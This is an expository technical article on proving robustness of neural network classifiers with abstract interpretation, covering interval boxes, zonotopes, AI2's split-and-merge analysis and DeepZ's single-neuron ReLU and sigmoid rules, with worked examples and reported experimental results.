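# Certifying neural networks by abstract interpretation: AI2, DeepPoly and linear bound propagation

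## What is to be proved, and the parts of an abstract interpreter

Neural network certification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set, even an infinite one. It addresses a weakness researchers found in otherwise accurate image classifiers, which can misclassify a picture when faint noise or a little brightness is added. A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no change within given limits causes a misclassification.

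Many certifiers use abstract interpretation, a theory that Cousot and Cousot (1977) set out in *Abstract interpretation* for analyzing computer programs. Such a certifier encloses all the inputs in a simple geometric shape instead of running the network on each one. It then computes a second shape that contains every output the first layer can produce from those inputs, and repeats this for each layer up to the network's output. Two systems from ETH Zurich applied the theory to neural networks. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) presented the first and reported that no existing sound analyzer could handle convolutional networks. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented the second, DeepPoly.

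### The network as a list of assignments

A feedforward network alternates between affine steps and activation steps. An affine step takes the vector z from the previous layer and computes Wz + b, where the weight matrix W and the bias vector b are fixed by training. An activation step applies a nonlinear function to each component separately, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each component of these vectors is called a neuron. Convolutional layers need no separate treatment, because sliding a filter across an image is the same as multiplying by a large matrix in which the same few weights recur and most other entries are zero. A classifier has one output neuron for each class and picks the class with the largest output.

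Since nothing in this computation loops, a network is a short kind of program, a list of assignments that the computer executes once each, in order. Singh and colleagues explain DeepPoly on a network small enough to check by hand:

x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2

x5 = max(0, x3) and x6 = max(0, x4)

x7 = x5 + x6 and x8 = x5 − x6

x9 = max(0, x7) and x10 = max(0, x8)

x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 and x12 = x10

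The inputs x1 and x2 are the two pixels of a hypothetical image, and each can take any value in [−1, 1]. The outputs x11 and x12 are the scores of two classes. For example, when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, the hidden neurons x5 and x6 take the values 1.5 and 0.5, the outputs are 4 and 1, and the network predicts the first class. The task is to prove that x11 exceeds x12 for every input in this range.

### The property

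*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) divides a specification into a precondition, which defines the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which defines which outputs the network may produce for them. The set of inputs that satisfy the precondition is the input region. The most common specification in the literature is local robustness. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines a network as locally robust at an input x with correct label y, for a bound epsilon, if it assigns y to every input within distance epsilon of x. If distance means the largest change in any one pixel, each pixel may move up or down by as much as epsilon independently of the others, so the region is a box.

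Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on another kind of region, defined by brightening. A pixel whose value is at least 1 − δ may rise to any value up to 1, and every other pixel stays fixed. With δ = 0.2, the three-pixel image (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) gives a region in which the first pixel is 0.6, the second ranges over [0.85, 1] and the third over [0.9, 1].

Local robustness covers only the inputs near one image, so a certifier has to start again for each new image. A global property, which does not refer to any particular test input, would give a stronger guarantee but is hard to write down for images, because a single pixel has no clear meaning of its own. A slight rotation should also leave an image's class unchanged, but a bound on the change in each pixel does not describe a rotation well. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, counts the choice of specification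 among the field's hardest and least discussed problems.

A certifier needs the property in numerical form. Suppose k is the correct class. For each other class j, the margin is output k minus output j, a function of the input. The network classifies an input as k exactly when every margin is positive. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the property holds if each has a lower bound above zero over the whole input region. The small network has two classes and therefore one margin, x11 − x12.

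There are too many possible inputs to test one by one. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 images, about 10^236. Gehr and colleagues take a digit 8 with 84 pixels bright enough to be brightened further and count more than 10^1154 variants in 64-bit arithmetic. Attack programs search for a misclassified input by following the network's gradient. Finding one disproves the property, but a failed search does not prove it, because the program may have missed a misclassified input.

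### Domain, concretization, transformer

Let f be the function that one step of the network computes, and let f(X) be the set of all f(x) with x in X. Let N be the whole network, X the input region and C the set of acceptable outputs. Certification requires proving that N(X) lies inside C. N(X) is hard to calculate in general because each ReLU can fold the set along a line, and each fold can double the number of flat pieces.

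An abstract interpreter therefore replaces the exact set of reachable values with a larger set that has a short description. Its abstract domain is the family of shapes it can use for this larger set. The simplest domain is boxes, which give each neuron its own interval. Zonotopes and polyhedra can also record relations between neurons, but they require more computation. A single shape from the domain is called an abstract element, and the computer stores only its description. For example, the pair of intervals ([0, 2], [1, 3]) is stored as four numbers. The concretization function, written γ, maps a description to the set it represents, which in this example is the infinitely many points of a square.

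The remaining part is the abstract transformer. For each operation f in the network, the interpreter needs a rule f# that takes an abstract element before the operation and returns one for after it. The rule has to satisfy one condition, soundness:

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every abstract element a.

The real operation must map every point that the first shape represents to a point that the second shape represents, because any result left out could be the misclassified image. The second shape may also represent other points.

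For boxes, the sum of two neurons with intervals [l, u] and [l', u'] has the interval [l + l', u + u']. This is sound because if x ≥ l and y ≥ l', then x + y ≥ l + l', and the same reasoning applies to the upper bounds. Multiplying by a negative weight before the addition swaps the two ends of an interval, since the largest input then gives the smallest product. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of [l, u] gives the output interval [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

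Sound transformers compose, so we can prove soundness for a network one layer at a time. Let g follow f. The set f(γ(a)) lies inside γ(f#(a)) because f# is sound. Applying g to both sets preserves the inclusion, so g(f(γ(a))) lies inside g(γ(f#(a))). That set lies inside γ(g#(f#(a))) because g# is sound. Applying f# and then g# is therefore a sound transformer for applying f and then g, and the same argument extends to any number of layers. A new kind of layer needs only one new rule and one new proof, whatever layers surround it.

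The interpreter starts from an abstract element whose concretization contains the whole input region and ends with an output element that encloses N(X). It then checks whether the concretization of that output element lies inside C. If it does, N(X) does too, and the property is proved. If it does not, the approximation may have been too coarse (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026, *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*).

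The AI2 paper gives an example of the second case. A function maps (x1, x2) to (2·x1 − x2, x2), the inputs are the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the property requires the first output to be at least −2. The property holds, because the smallest first output for these points is −1. The tightest box around the points is [0, 2] × [1, 3], which also contains (0, 3). That point is not one of the inputs, but its first output is −3, so the proof with boxes fails. A zonotope around the same four points gives a lower bound of −2, which proves the property.

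A certifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property of the kind it handles. Abstract interpreters for networks are sound but in general incomplete, so they return either "proved" or "don't know". Complete certifiers exist for ReLU networks. Many of them encode the network exactly as a system of constraints and pass it to a solver, which returns either a proof or a counterexample. However, the running time of the known exact methods grows exponentially in the worst case, and Singh, Laurel and colleagues cite a 2017 result of Katz and colleagues that deciding robustness for feedforward ReLU networks is NP-complete.

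(Theorists of abstract interpretation also use "complete" for something stricter. In *Elusive but Coverable* (2026), a paper on that theory, an abstract interpretation is complete when it loses no precision at all compared with abstracting the exact result, which the paper describes as rare. Work on network certification mostly uses the other sense.)

### Boxes on the small network

With both inputs in [−1, 1], the box rules give [−2, 2] for x3 and x4, and ReLU cuts these to [0, 2] for x5 and x6. Adding the two resulting intervals gives [0, 4] for x7, and subtracting them gives [−2, 2] for x8. ReLU leaves the interval for x7 unchanged and cuts the one for x8, so x9 lies in [0, 4] and x10 in [0, 2]. The outputs x11 and x12 therefore lie in [1, 7] and [0, 2], respectively.

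We can find the true range of x7 by checking the signs of x3 and x4. If both are positive, x7 equals (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, x7 equals that one, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, x7 is 0. The true range of x7 is therefore [0, 2], half the width of its box interval.

| Quantity | True range | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| x3, x4 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
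| x5, x6 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7, x9 | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |
| x8 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x10, x12 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 5] | [1, 7] |
| Margin, by subtracting the output intervals | [1, 3] | [−1, 7] |
| Margin, as x9 + 1 | [1, 3] | [1, 5] |

The intervals lose precision at x7. For x5 to reach 2, both inputs must be 1, and then x4 = 0 and x6 = 0. So x5 and x6 never reach 2 together, but a box keeps a separate interval for each neuron and doesn't record how they vary together. Albarghouthi gives a minimal example of this effect, a network that computes x + (−x). The answer is always 0, yet for x in [0, 1] the box rules return [−1, 1]. Each of the two rules gives the best possible interval for the box it receives. Precision is lost between them, when the box [0, 1] × [−1, 0] replaces the line of points (x, −x).

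The obvious way to bound the margin from below is to subtract the highest x12 from the lowest x11, which gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the proof fails. Tighter bounds on the outputs would not help, because the true ranges, [1, 5] and [0, 2], also give −1. Singh and colleagues have the same problem in the DeepPoly paper, where tighter bounds on x11 still leave [−1, 5.5] for the difference. A margin of −1 would require x10 to be 0 when computing x11 and 2 when computing x12, which is impossible for a single input.

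The remedy is to do the subtraction before bounding anything. Both outputs are affine functions of x9 and x10, so their difference is one too:

x11 − x12 = (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1.

The x10 terms cancel. In a larger network, the certifier subtracts the rival class's row of weights and bias from those of the correct class, so the last affine step outputs margins directly. With x9 in [0, 4], the margin lies in [1, 5]. Its lower bound is positive, so the box analysis proves the property. This lower bound is tight because the margin is exactly 1 at x1 = −1 and x2 = 0, where both first-layer ReLUs output zero.

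Boxes succeeded here largely because the proof needed only a lower bound on x9, which follows directly from the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative. They could not have proved that x7 never exceeds 3, although this is true, because their upper bound for x7 is 4. In deep networks such excess accumulates from layer to layer, and it also loosens the lower bounds once negative weights turn upper bounds into lower ones.

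### Unstable neurons and the triangle

To be more precise than boxes, a domain has to relate each neuron to the neurons that feed it. This is easy for affine steps, since an equation such as x3 = x1 + x2 is already such a relation, but harder for ReLU. Suppose a ReLU has input x and output y, and the computed bounds on x are l and u. If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is inactive and y = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is active and y = x. Both relations are exact. If l < 0 < u, the graph of the function bends inside the interval, and the neuron is called unstable.

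In the small network, the ReLUs applied to x3, x4 and x8 are unstable, each with the input interval [−2, 2], and the one applied to x7 is active. Stability depends on the certifier's bounds as well as on the network, so loose bounds can make a ReLU count as unstable even though its input never changes sign.

For an unstable neuron the graph consists of two line segments, a flat one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising one from there to (u, u). No single linear equation describes it, but three linear inequalities enclose it. Two are immediate, because max(0, x) is at least as large as each of its arguments:

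y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x.

The third comes from the straight line through the two end points (l, 0) and (u, u). The line rises by u over a distance of u − l, so its slope is u/(u − l), and the bound is

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The DeepPoly paper proves that the graph never rises above this line by checking each segment. For x < 0, y is 0, and the line is at or above 0 because x ≥ l. For x ≥ 0, y is x, so the claim is x(u − l) ≤ u(x − l). Subtracting xu from both sides gives −xl ≤ −ul, and dividing by −l, which is positive, gives x ≤ u. This holds because u is the upper bound on x.

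Together the three lines bound a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the graph, so every convex region that contains the graph must contain the triangle. This smallest convex region is called the triangle relaxation. For x5, with l = −2 and u = 2, the third line is x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1. The triangle has an area of 2, compared with 8 for the rectangle [−2, 2] × [0, 2] that boxes allow. At x3 = −2, the rectangle allows x5 to be as high as 2, while the triangle allows only 0. The triangle is least precise at the bend, where x3 = 0 and the true output is 0, but the triangle allows values up to 1.

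A box cannot represent the triangle's sloping sides because each of its constraints involves only one neuron. Zonotopes and DeepPoly's pairs of linear bounds can represent sloping lines, but neither can represent all three sides of the triangle at once.

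## AI2: pushing zonotopes through a network

Convex polyhedra can represent all three sides of the triangle, because a polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. AI2 can run on polyhedra, zonotopes or boxes because its rules use a few basic operations that all three domains support. Gehr and colleagues took the domains from Apron, a library for program analysis. The user's choice of domain largely determines how much AI2 can prove and how long it takes.

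### Three shapes around four points

The four points of the earlier example, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), show how the domains differ. Gehr and colleagues enclose them in one shape of each kind and count the points with integer coordinates inside. The box [0, 2] × [1, 3] contains 9. The polyhedron with the constraints

x2 ≤ 2·x1 + 1, x2 ≤ 4 − x1, x2 ≥ 1, x2 ≥ x1

contains 5, namely the four points themselves and (1, 2). Its corners are the four points, so no convex shape around them can be smaller. The zonotope consists of all points

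x1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2

x2 = 2 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e3

where e1, e2 and e3 each range over [−1, 1]. It contains 7 integer points, because it leaves out two corners of the box, (0, 3) and (2, 1). Both formulas contain e1, which cancels in the difference x1 − x2 = −1 + 0.5·e2 − 0.5·e3. The difference therefore stays between −2 and 0, but it is −3 at (0, 3) and 1 at (2, 1).

In general, a zonotope gives each neuron a formula

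x_i = c_i + g_i1·e1 + g_i2·e2 + … + g_im·em

with fixed numbers c and g. The variables e1 to em are the noise symbols. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010), in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection*, describe each one as an independent component of the total uncertainty, with an unknown value in [−1, 1]. Two neurons that share a symbol vary together to some extent. The range of a single neuron is easy to read off: it reaches from c_i minus the sum of the absolute values of its g's to c_i plus that sum. A box is the special case in which every neuron has a symbol of its own.

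Reversing the signs of all the symbols reflects a point through the centre c, so every zonotope is symmetric about c. This symmetry limits how closely a zonotope can fit a lopsided set such as the four points. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* traces the zonotope domain to a 2005 paper by Girard on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. It credits Gehr and colleagues with first using the domain on neural networks.

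Zonotopes suit neural networks because affine layers lose nothing on them. Write the zonotope as z = c + Ge, where e is the vector of noise symbols and the matrix G holds the coefficients. An affine step then gives

Wz + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)e.

This is another zonotope, with a new centre and coefficients but the same symbols and intervals. Each choice of e gives a point before the step and its exact image after it, so the new zonotope contains exactly the images of the original points. In the small network, the inputs are x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, which gives x3 = e1 + e2 and x4 = e1 − e2. The sum of x3 and x4 is 2·e1, which lies in [−2, 2], whereas boxes would give [−4, 4].

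### Every layer as a conditional affine map

AI2 expresses each layer using affine maps and case distinctions that choose between them. Gehr and colleagues call any such function a conditional affine transformation. A condition can require one entry of the vector to be at least as large as another, to be non-negative, or to be negative, and it can combine several such requirements.

A ReLU layer with n neurons becomes a chain of n case distinctions. If x_i ≥ 0, the case distinction for neuron i leaves the vector unchanged. If x_i < 0, it multiplies the vector by the identity matrix with row i replaced by zeros, which sets x_i to zero and keeps the other entries.

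The only case distinctions in a convolution come from its ReLUs, since the rest is a matrix multiplication. For a 4 × 4 image and a 2 × 2 filter, the matrix has 16 columns, one for each pixel, and 9 rows, one for each position of the filter.

Max pooling replaces each block of pixels with its largest value. AI2 first multiplies by a matrix that reorders the pixels so that each block's pixels are adjacent. It then needs one case distinction per block, with a case for each pixel that might be the largest. In the paper's example, the first block contains 0, 1, 2 and −4, so the third case applies, and its matrix keeps only the 2. The certifier has to consider all four cases because it processes many images at once, and the largest pixel can differ between them.

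### Splitting and merging a shape

To handle a case distinction, AI2 splits the shape according to the conditions, transforms each part, and merges the results. The splitting operation, called meet and written ⊓, takes a shape and a condition and returns a shape that contains every point of the original satisfying the condition. The merging operation, called join and written ⊔, takes two shapes and returns one that contains both. For a function that applies f1 under condition E1 and f2 under condition E2, the abstract transformer is

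f#(a) = f1#(a ⊓ E1) ⊔ f2#(a ⊓ E2).

With more cases, the join has more terms. The rule is sound because each point satisfies one of the conditions, so its result lies in one of the parts and therefore in the merged shape. If a ReLU is stable, one of the two meets is empty, so the join adds nothing and the step is exact.

Gehr and colleagues follow the zonotope around the four points through one layer, which computes h1 = 2·x1 − x2 and h2 = x2 and applies ReLU to both. The affine step gives

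h1 = 0.5·e1 + e2 − 0.5·e3

h2 = 2 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e3.

Here h1 ranges over [−2, 2] and is unstable, while h2 ranges over [1, 3] and is active. The shape is a hexagon, and AI2 must cut it along the line h1 = 0. The part with h1 ≥ 0 is a pentagon with corners (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 3). A pentagon is never centrally symmetric, so no zonotope can represent it exactly. The meet encloses the pentagon by narrowing the interval of e2 from [−1, 1] to [0, 1].

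This narrowing is sound because every point of the pentagon stays in the narrowed zonotope, even though the condition h1 ≥ 0 does not force e2 to be positive. For example, e1 = 1, e2 = −0.5 and e3 = −1 give h1 = 0.5 and the point (0.5, 2). The narrowed zonotope still contains this point, because e1 = 0, e2 = 0.5 and e3 = 0 produce it too.

For the part with h1 < 0, AI2 narrows e2 to [−1, 0] and sets the first coordinate to zero, which leaves the line segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3). This segment lies inside the zonotope for h1 ≥ 0, so the join returns that zonotope unchanged. The ReLU on h2 changes nothing.

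Spurious points, which no input produces, enter this example in two places. The initial zonotope replaces four inputs with a hexagon. The meet then adds a triangle with corners (0, 1), (−1, 2) and (0, 3). The first coordinate is negative throughout this triangle except on one edge, and a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The join adds no spurious points here because one part contains the other. If neither part contained the other, the merged shape would also have to cover the gap between them.

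The property to prove is that the second output is at least as large as the first. In the zonotope, the second output minus the first is 2 − e2 + e3, which is never below 0, so the proof succeeds. Boxes give [0, 3] for the first output and [1, 3] for the second, so the difference could be as low as −2 and the proof fails. However, boxes prove that the first output is never negative, which the zonotope cannot prove because of the spurious triangle. A zonotope is usually more precise than a box, but with this transformer that isn't true for every property.

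AI2's general check negates the property to get a list of alternatives, such as "class 3 scores higher than the correct class", and then takes the meet of the output shape with each alternative. If every meet is empty, no point of the shape violates the property.

### Sets of zonotopes

AI2 can also postpone merging. Its bounded powerset domain represents a set of activations as the union of up to N shapes, so a join can keep both parts. The limit is necessary because each unstable ReLU can double the number of shapes, and twenty of them could produce more than a million. When a set grows beyond N, AI2 merges the two shapes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres, and repeats this until N remain. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares AI2 with ExactReach, which computes the exact output set without any joins but scales much worse.

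Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give a network for which two zonotopes suffice and one does not. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie in [0, 1], and its hidden neurons are

r1 = max(0, x1 − 3·x2 + 1) and r2 = 3·x2 + 1.

The second neuron is always positive, so its ReLU leaves it unchanged. The scores are r1 + 1.1·r2 − 3 for class A and −r1 + r2 + 1.2 for class B, and the property to prove is that B always scores higher. After the join, the single zonotope contains the point r1 = 2, r2 = 2, where both classes score 1.2, so the proof fails. No input produces this point, because r2 = 2 requires x2 = 1/3, and then r1 is at most 1. If the analysis keeps the two parts of the split separate, neither contains a violating point and the proof succeeds.

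### Tests on brightened images

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on 10 images from MNIST and 10 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image they used six brightening bounds δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, giving 60 properties per dataset. On each dataset they trained one convolutional network and seven fully connected ones. The largest fully connected network, 9 × 200, has nine layers of 200 neurons.

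| Method, on the 9 × 200 networks | MNIST properties proved | CIFAR-10 properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 11 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Zonotopes | 43 of 60 | 35 of 60 |
| Sets of up to 64 zonotopes | 45 of 60 | no total given |
| Reluplex, one hour per property | 0 of 60 | no total given |

The figure of 45 conflicts with another result in the same paper, that sets of 64 zonotopes proved more MNIST properties than single zonotopes at each of the four largest bounds. That would require at least 47 proofs. Either way, most of the gain over boxes comes from using a single zonotope, and the other 63 add only a little.

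The table omits polyhedra because analyzing the smallest networks with them took several days. In *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the join, which makes the ReLU step exponential in time and memory in the worst case. The join of two polyhedra is the smallest convex shape containing both, and it can have far more faces than either. Analysis with zonotopes took less than 10 seconds per property on average for the fully connected MNIST networks.

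On the convolutional MNIST network, AI2 proved no properties with boxes for δ of 0.025 or more, but with zonotopes it proved 80% of them at both 0.025 and 0.045. It took at most a minute and a half per property on this network, and up to an hour on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network. Zonotopes had a smaller advantage on CIFAR-10, where AI2 proved the same properties with either domain at the two largest bounds.

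Reluplex, the complete solver in the comparison, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs. According to Kwiatkowska and Zhang, it works with trial values that may violate some ReLU equations and repairs the violations one by one. If repeated repairs of the same ReLU fail, it splits the problem into an active and an inactive case. On networks of up to 600 neurons, it usually finished within minutes and proved roughly the same properties as AI2, apart from some runs that crashed. This agreement is better evidence of AI2's precision than the results on large networks, because a complete solver proves every true property when it finishes.

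On the 6 × 200 network, AI2 proved 57 properties using sets of 64 zonotopes, and Reluplex proved 3. Gehr and colleagues also tried Reluplex without a time limit on properties that AI2 had already proved, and it often ran for more than 24 hours. Reluplex disproved some properties of the 9 × 200 network.

Ten images are too few to estimate how often AI2 succeeds on a dataset. Even if they were a random sample, 8 proofs out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 97%. The 60 properties are not 60 independent trials either, because the six regions around each image are nested. The comparison between domains is more reliable because both were tested on the same images and bounds, and a difference of 0 versus 8 proofs out of 10 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

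The smallest bound, δ = 0.001, probably doesn't test robustness. Both datasets store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the experiment simply divided them by 255, the brightest value below 1 is 254/255, or about 0.996. Only pixels of at least 0.999 may change at this bound, and those already equal 1, so the region contains only the original image and running the network once is enough to check the property. Ten of the eleven properties that boxes proved on MNIST would then be trivial, and boxes proved none above δ = 0.005. Reluplex would also have failed on ten trivial properties of the 9 × 200 network, so its score of zero may partly reflect its implementation.

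Brightening is also a mild test even at the larger bounds, because no pixel rises by more than 0.085. These results therefore provide little evidence about robustness to noise that can change every pixel in either direction.

Anderson and colleagues later ran a larger test, with 602 brightening properties on seven networks. They didn't have the original program, so they reimplemented AI2 from its description. Each property got 1,000 seconds of processor time. With sets of 64 zonotopes, AI2 ran out of time on every property of the convolutional network. Their own system, Charon, solved 84.7% more properties than AI2 with single zonotopes and 59.7% more than AI2 with sets of 64. Part of this lead comes from Charon's ability to disprove properties. It found counterexamples for 123 of the 585 properties on fully connected networks, and AI2 could have settled none of those 123.

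### Comparing defences

Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare methods of training networks to resist attacks. They retrained the convolutional MNIST network with three defences. GSS adds a penalty based on FGSM to the training objective. FGSM is an attack that shifts the image one step in a direction computed from the network's gradient. Ensemble also uses attacks on other networks. MMSTV trains the network on images altered by a stronger attack that takes several such steps.

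The input region for this experiment is a line segment that starts at the original image and extends a distance δ in the direction of the FGSM attack. A line segment is a zonotope with one noise symbol, so AI2 represents it exactly. For each of 20 random images, the experiment used binary search to find the largest δ at which AI2 could prove that the class stays the same.

| Training | Average verified δ |
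|---|---|
| No defence | 0.026 |
| GSS | 0.031 |
| Ensemble | 0.042 |
| MMSTV | 0.209 |

MMSTV had the largest verified bound on all 20 images, so its first place is unlikely to be due to the small sample. The gap between GSS and the undefended network is much less certain. A verified bound is a lower limit on the distance at which the class first changes. A defence can raise this bound by making the network more robust or by making it easier to analyse, for instance by reducing the number of unstable neurons, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects. Since the region is a line, the proofs cover only one direction of attack.

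### What splitting and merging cost

On the small network, whether the proof succeeds depends on the choice of join. The zonotope x3 = e1 + e2, x4 = e1 − e2 is a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Three of these corners have x3 ≥ 0, and reaching them requires both ends of the intervals for e1 and e2. Neither interval can shrink, so a meet that narrows these intervals returns the whole diamond.

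The half with x3 < 0 becomes the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2), which lies inside the diamond. A join that checks for this returns the diamond, as in the paper's example. The ReLU on x4 works the same way, so x5 = e1 + e2 and x6 = e1 − e2. The next affine step gives x7 = 2·e1 and x8 = 2·e2. Each now depends on only one symbol, so narrowing is exact, and the margin x9 + 1 gets its true range, [1, 3], as bounds. Boxes had given [1, 5].

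Gehr and colleagues cite a paper by Ghorbal and colleagues for the meet, and the join in that paper works on one neuron at a time. For x5 it compares the range [−2, 2] from one half with the single value 0 from the other. Because these ranges have no end point in common, the join discards the formula and returns 2·e3, where e3 is a new symbol. Likewise, x6 becomes 2·e4. The two neurons no longer share a symbol, so x7 ranges over [−4, 4]. After one more such join, x9 is 4·e5 and the margin's bounds are [−3, 5], so the proof fails, although boxes could complete it.

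Both joins are sound, but neither is the natural choice in general. Ghorbal and colleagues point out that two zonotopes usually have no smallest zonotope containing them both, and that an intersection has no best enclosing zonotope either. Testing for containment is also difficult. They order zonotopes by a slightly stricter criterion, and deciding even that can take time exponential in the number of noise symbols.

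The analysis is slow because each case distinction involves the whole shape. A layer with 200 unstable neurons needs 200 rounds of splitting and merging, and every round processes the formulas of all 200 neurons. The join of Ghorbal and colleagues can also add a new symbol for each neuron, which slows later steps. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* mentions the common remedy of eliminating some symbols from time to time, which loses more precision.

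Ghorbal and colleagues proposed keeping each condition as an extra constraint on the noise symbols, so that the meet loses less precision, but this takes more time. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) tests a recent certifier on a small network with 7 inputs. One analysis took about 0.006 seconds with plain zonotopes and 0.03 seconds with constrained ones. With constrained zonotopes, the certifier split the input region far less often, but the complete proofs still took longer.

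*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) attributes most of AI2's lost speed and precision to the join. The paper replaces the splitting and merging with a single rule that changes only the formula of the neuron it is applied to. On 100 MNIST images and a network with 610 hidden neurons, the new rule proved more properties than AI2 in less time.

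## Zonotope rules made for activation functions

DeepZ, a certifier by Singh and colleagues, replaces AI2's splitting and merging with a single-neuron rule. It uses the same zonotopes and exact affine step as AI2, and adds rules for sigmoid and tanh, two smooth activation functions that AI2 could not handle.

### Two parallel lines around the ReLU

Suppose a ReLU has input x, output y and computed bounds l < 0 < u. A zonotope needs a formula for y that is linear in the noise symbols. A multiple of x plus a constant would be linear, but it describes a straight line and the graph of the ReLU has a bend. DeepZ therefore adds a new symbol e to cover the error:

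y = s·x + c + m·e, with e in [−1, 1].

For a given x, y can lie anywhere between s·x + c − m and s·x + c + m. This interval has length 2m at every x, because e ranges over [−1, 1] whatever values the other symbols take. The formula therefore encloses the graph in a strip between two parallel lines. No choice of s, c and m can reproduce the triangle relaxation, because its height is zero at x = l and x = u and largest at x = 0.

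In a published review of the paper by Singh and colleagues, a reviewer asked why a certifier should use a parallelogram when the triangle is tighter. The parallelogram simplifies the next layer because it gives each neuron a single formula, so the affine step is still a matrix multiplication and the bounds are still sums of absolute values. With the triangle's three inequalities, the certifier would generally have to solve a linear program for each bound.

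To find the best slope, consider max(0, x) − s·x, the height of the graph above a line of slope s through the origin. For s between 0 and 1, this height is zero at x = 0 and grows towards both ends, where it reaches −s·l and (1 − s)·u. The strip must be as tall as the larger of these two numbers. Increasing s raises the first and lowers the second, so the strip is shortest when they are equal:

−s·l = (1 − s)·u, which gives s = u/(u − l).

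Slopes below 0 or above 1 only make the strip taller. Since the strip's width is always u − l, the shortest strip also has the smallest area. Its lower line is y = s·x, and its upper line is y = s·(x − l), the top side of the triangle. The formula follows the line midway between them, and the new symbol covers half the height in each direction:

y = s·x + m + m·e, with s = u/(u − l) and m = −s·l/2.

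The area of this parallelogram is −l·u, twice that of the triangle. For l = −2 and u = 2, s and m are both 0.5 and the area is 4, half that of the rectangle from the box domain.

The rule is sound for the whole vector of neurons, not just for x and y. Each point of the old zonotope is produced by some values of the old symbols. With those values fixed, the true ReLU output lies between the two lines, so some value of e produces it exactly. The other neurons keep their values because their formulas don't contain e. According to *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), a program called ProveSound can automatically prove DeepZ's rules sound. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) specifies the DeepZ certifier in 14 lines.

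Applying the rule to one neuron takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols. A computer can process the neurons in a layer in parallel because computing one neuron's new formula doesn't require another's. However, every unstable neuron adds a symbol that must be tracked through all later layers.

Singh and colleagues prove that this rule gives the smallest area in the plane of x and y among rules that change only the formula for y. The volume of the whole zonotope would be a more direct measure of precision, but they reject it because minimizing it takes too much computation. Minimizing the area at each neuron does not guarantee the best bound on the margin.

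The rule is still in use. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses zonotopes to follow two inputs through a network together and bound the difference between them. Its certifier handles networks with 500 ReLUs, while the previous method for this kind of global robustness had reached 15 ReLUs.

### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x), rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve that is steepest at x = 0. Tanh has a similar curve from −1 to 1. Neither curve has a straight piece, so neither function has a counterpart to a stable ReLU. Every sigmoid or tanh neuron needs an approximation and a new symbol, unless its input can take only one value.

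For an S-shaped function f, DeepZ requires the output range to be exactly [f(l), f(u)]. The lower line must then pass through the left end of the curve, (l, f(l)), and the upper line through the right end, (u, f(u)). Both lines get the slope

s = min(f′(l), f′(u)),

where f′ is the slope of the curve. Between l and u the curve is at least this steep everywhere, because its slope increases up to x = 0 and decreases after it. The curve therefore stays above the line that starts at its left end and below the line that finishes at its right end. A larger s would let the curve cross one of the lines, and a smaller s would make the strip taller. The new formula is

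y = s·x + ½(f(u) + f(l) − s(u + l)) + ½(f(u) − f(l) − s(u − l))·e,

where e is again the new noise symbol.

For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], this gives y ≈ 0.105·x + 0.5 + 0.171·e. The strip is 0.34 high, compared with 0.76 for a box. On [−5, 5] the slope falls to 0.007 and the strip is 93% as tall as the box, so the formula retains almost none of y's dependence on x.

DeepZ's sigmoid rule has the smallest area only among rules that keep the output range exact. Dropping that requirement allows a thinner strip. On [−2, 2], a strip parallel to the straight line between the curve's two ends would be only 0.08 tall, but it would allow outputs from 0.08 to 0.92, while the true range is 0.12 to 0.88. *PaRoT* (2020) describes a way to build strips without this requirement by finding the points where the curve runs parallel to the strip's edges, which for the sigmoid means solving a quadratic equation.

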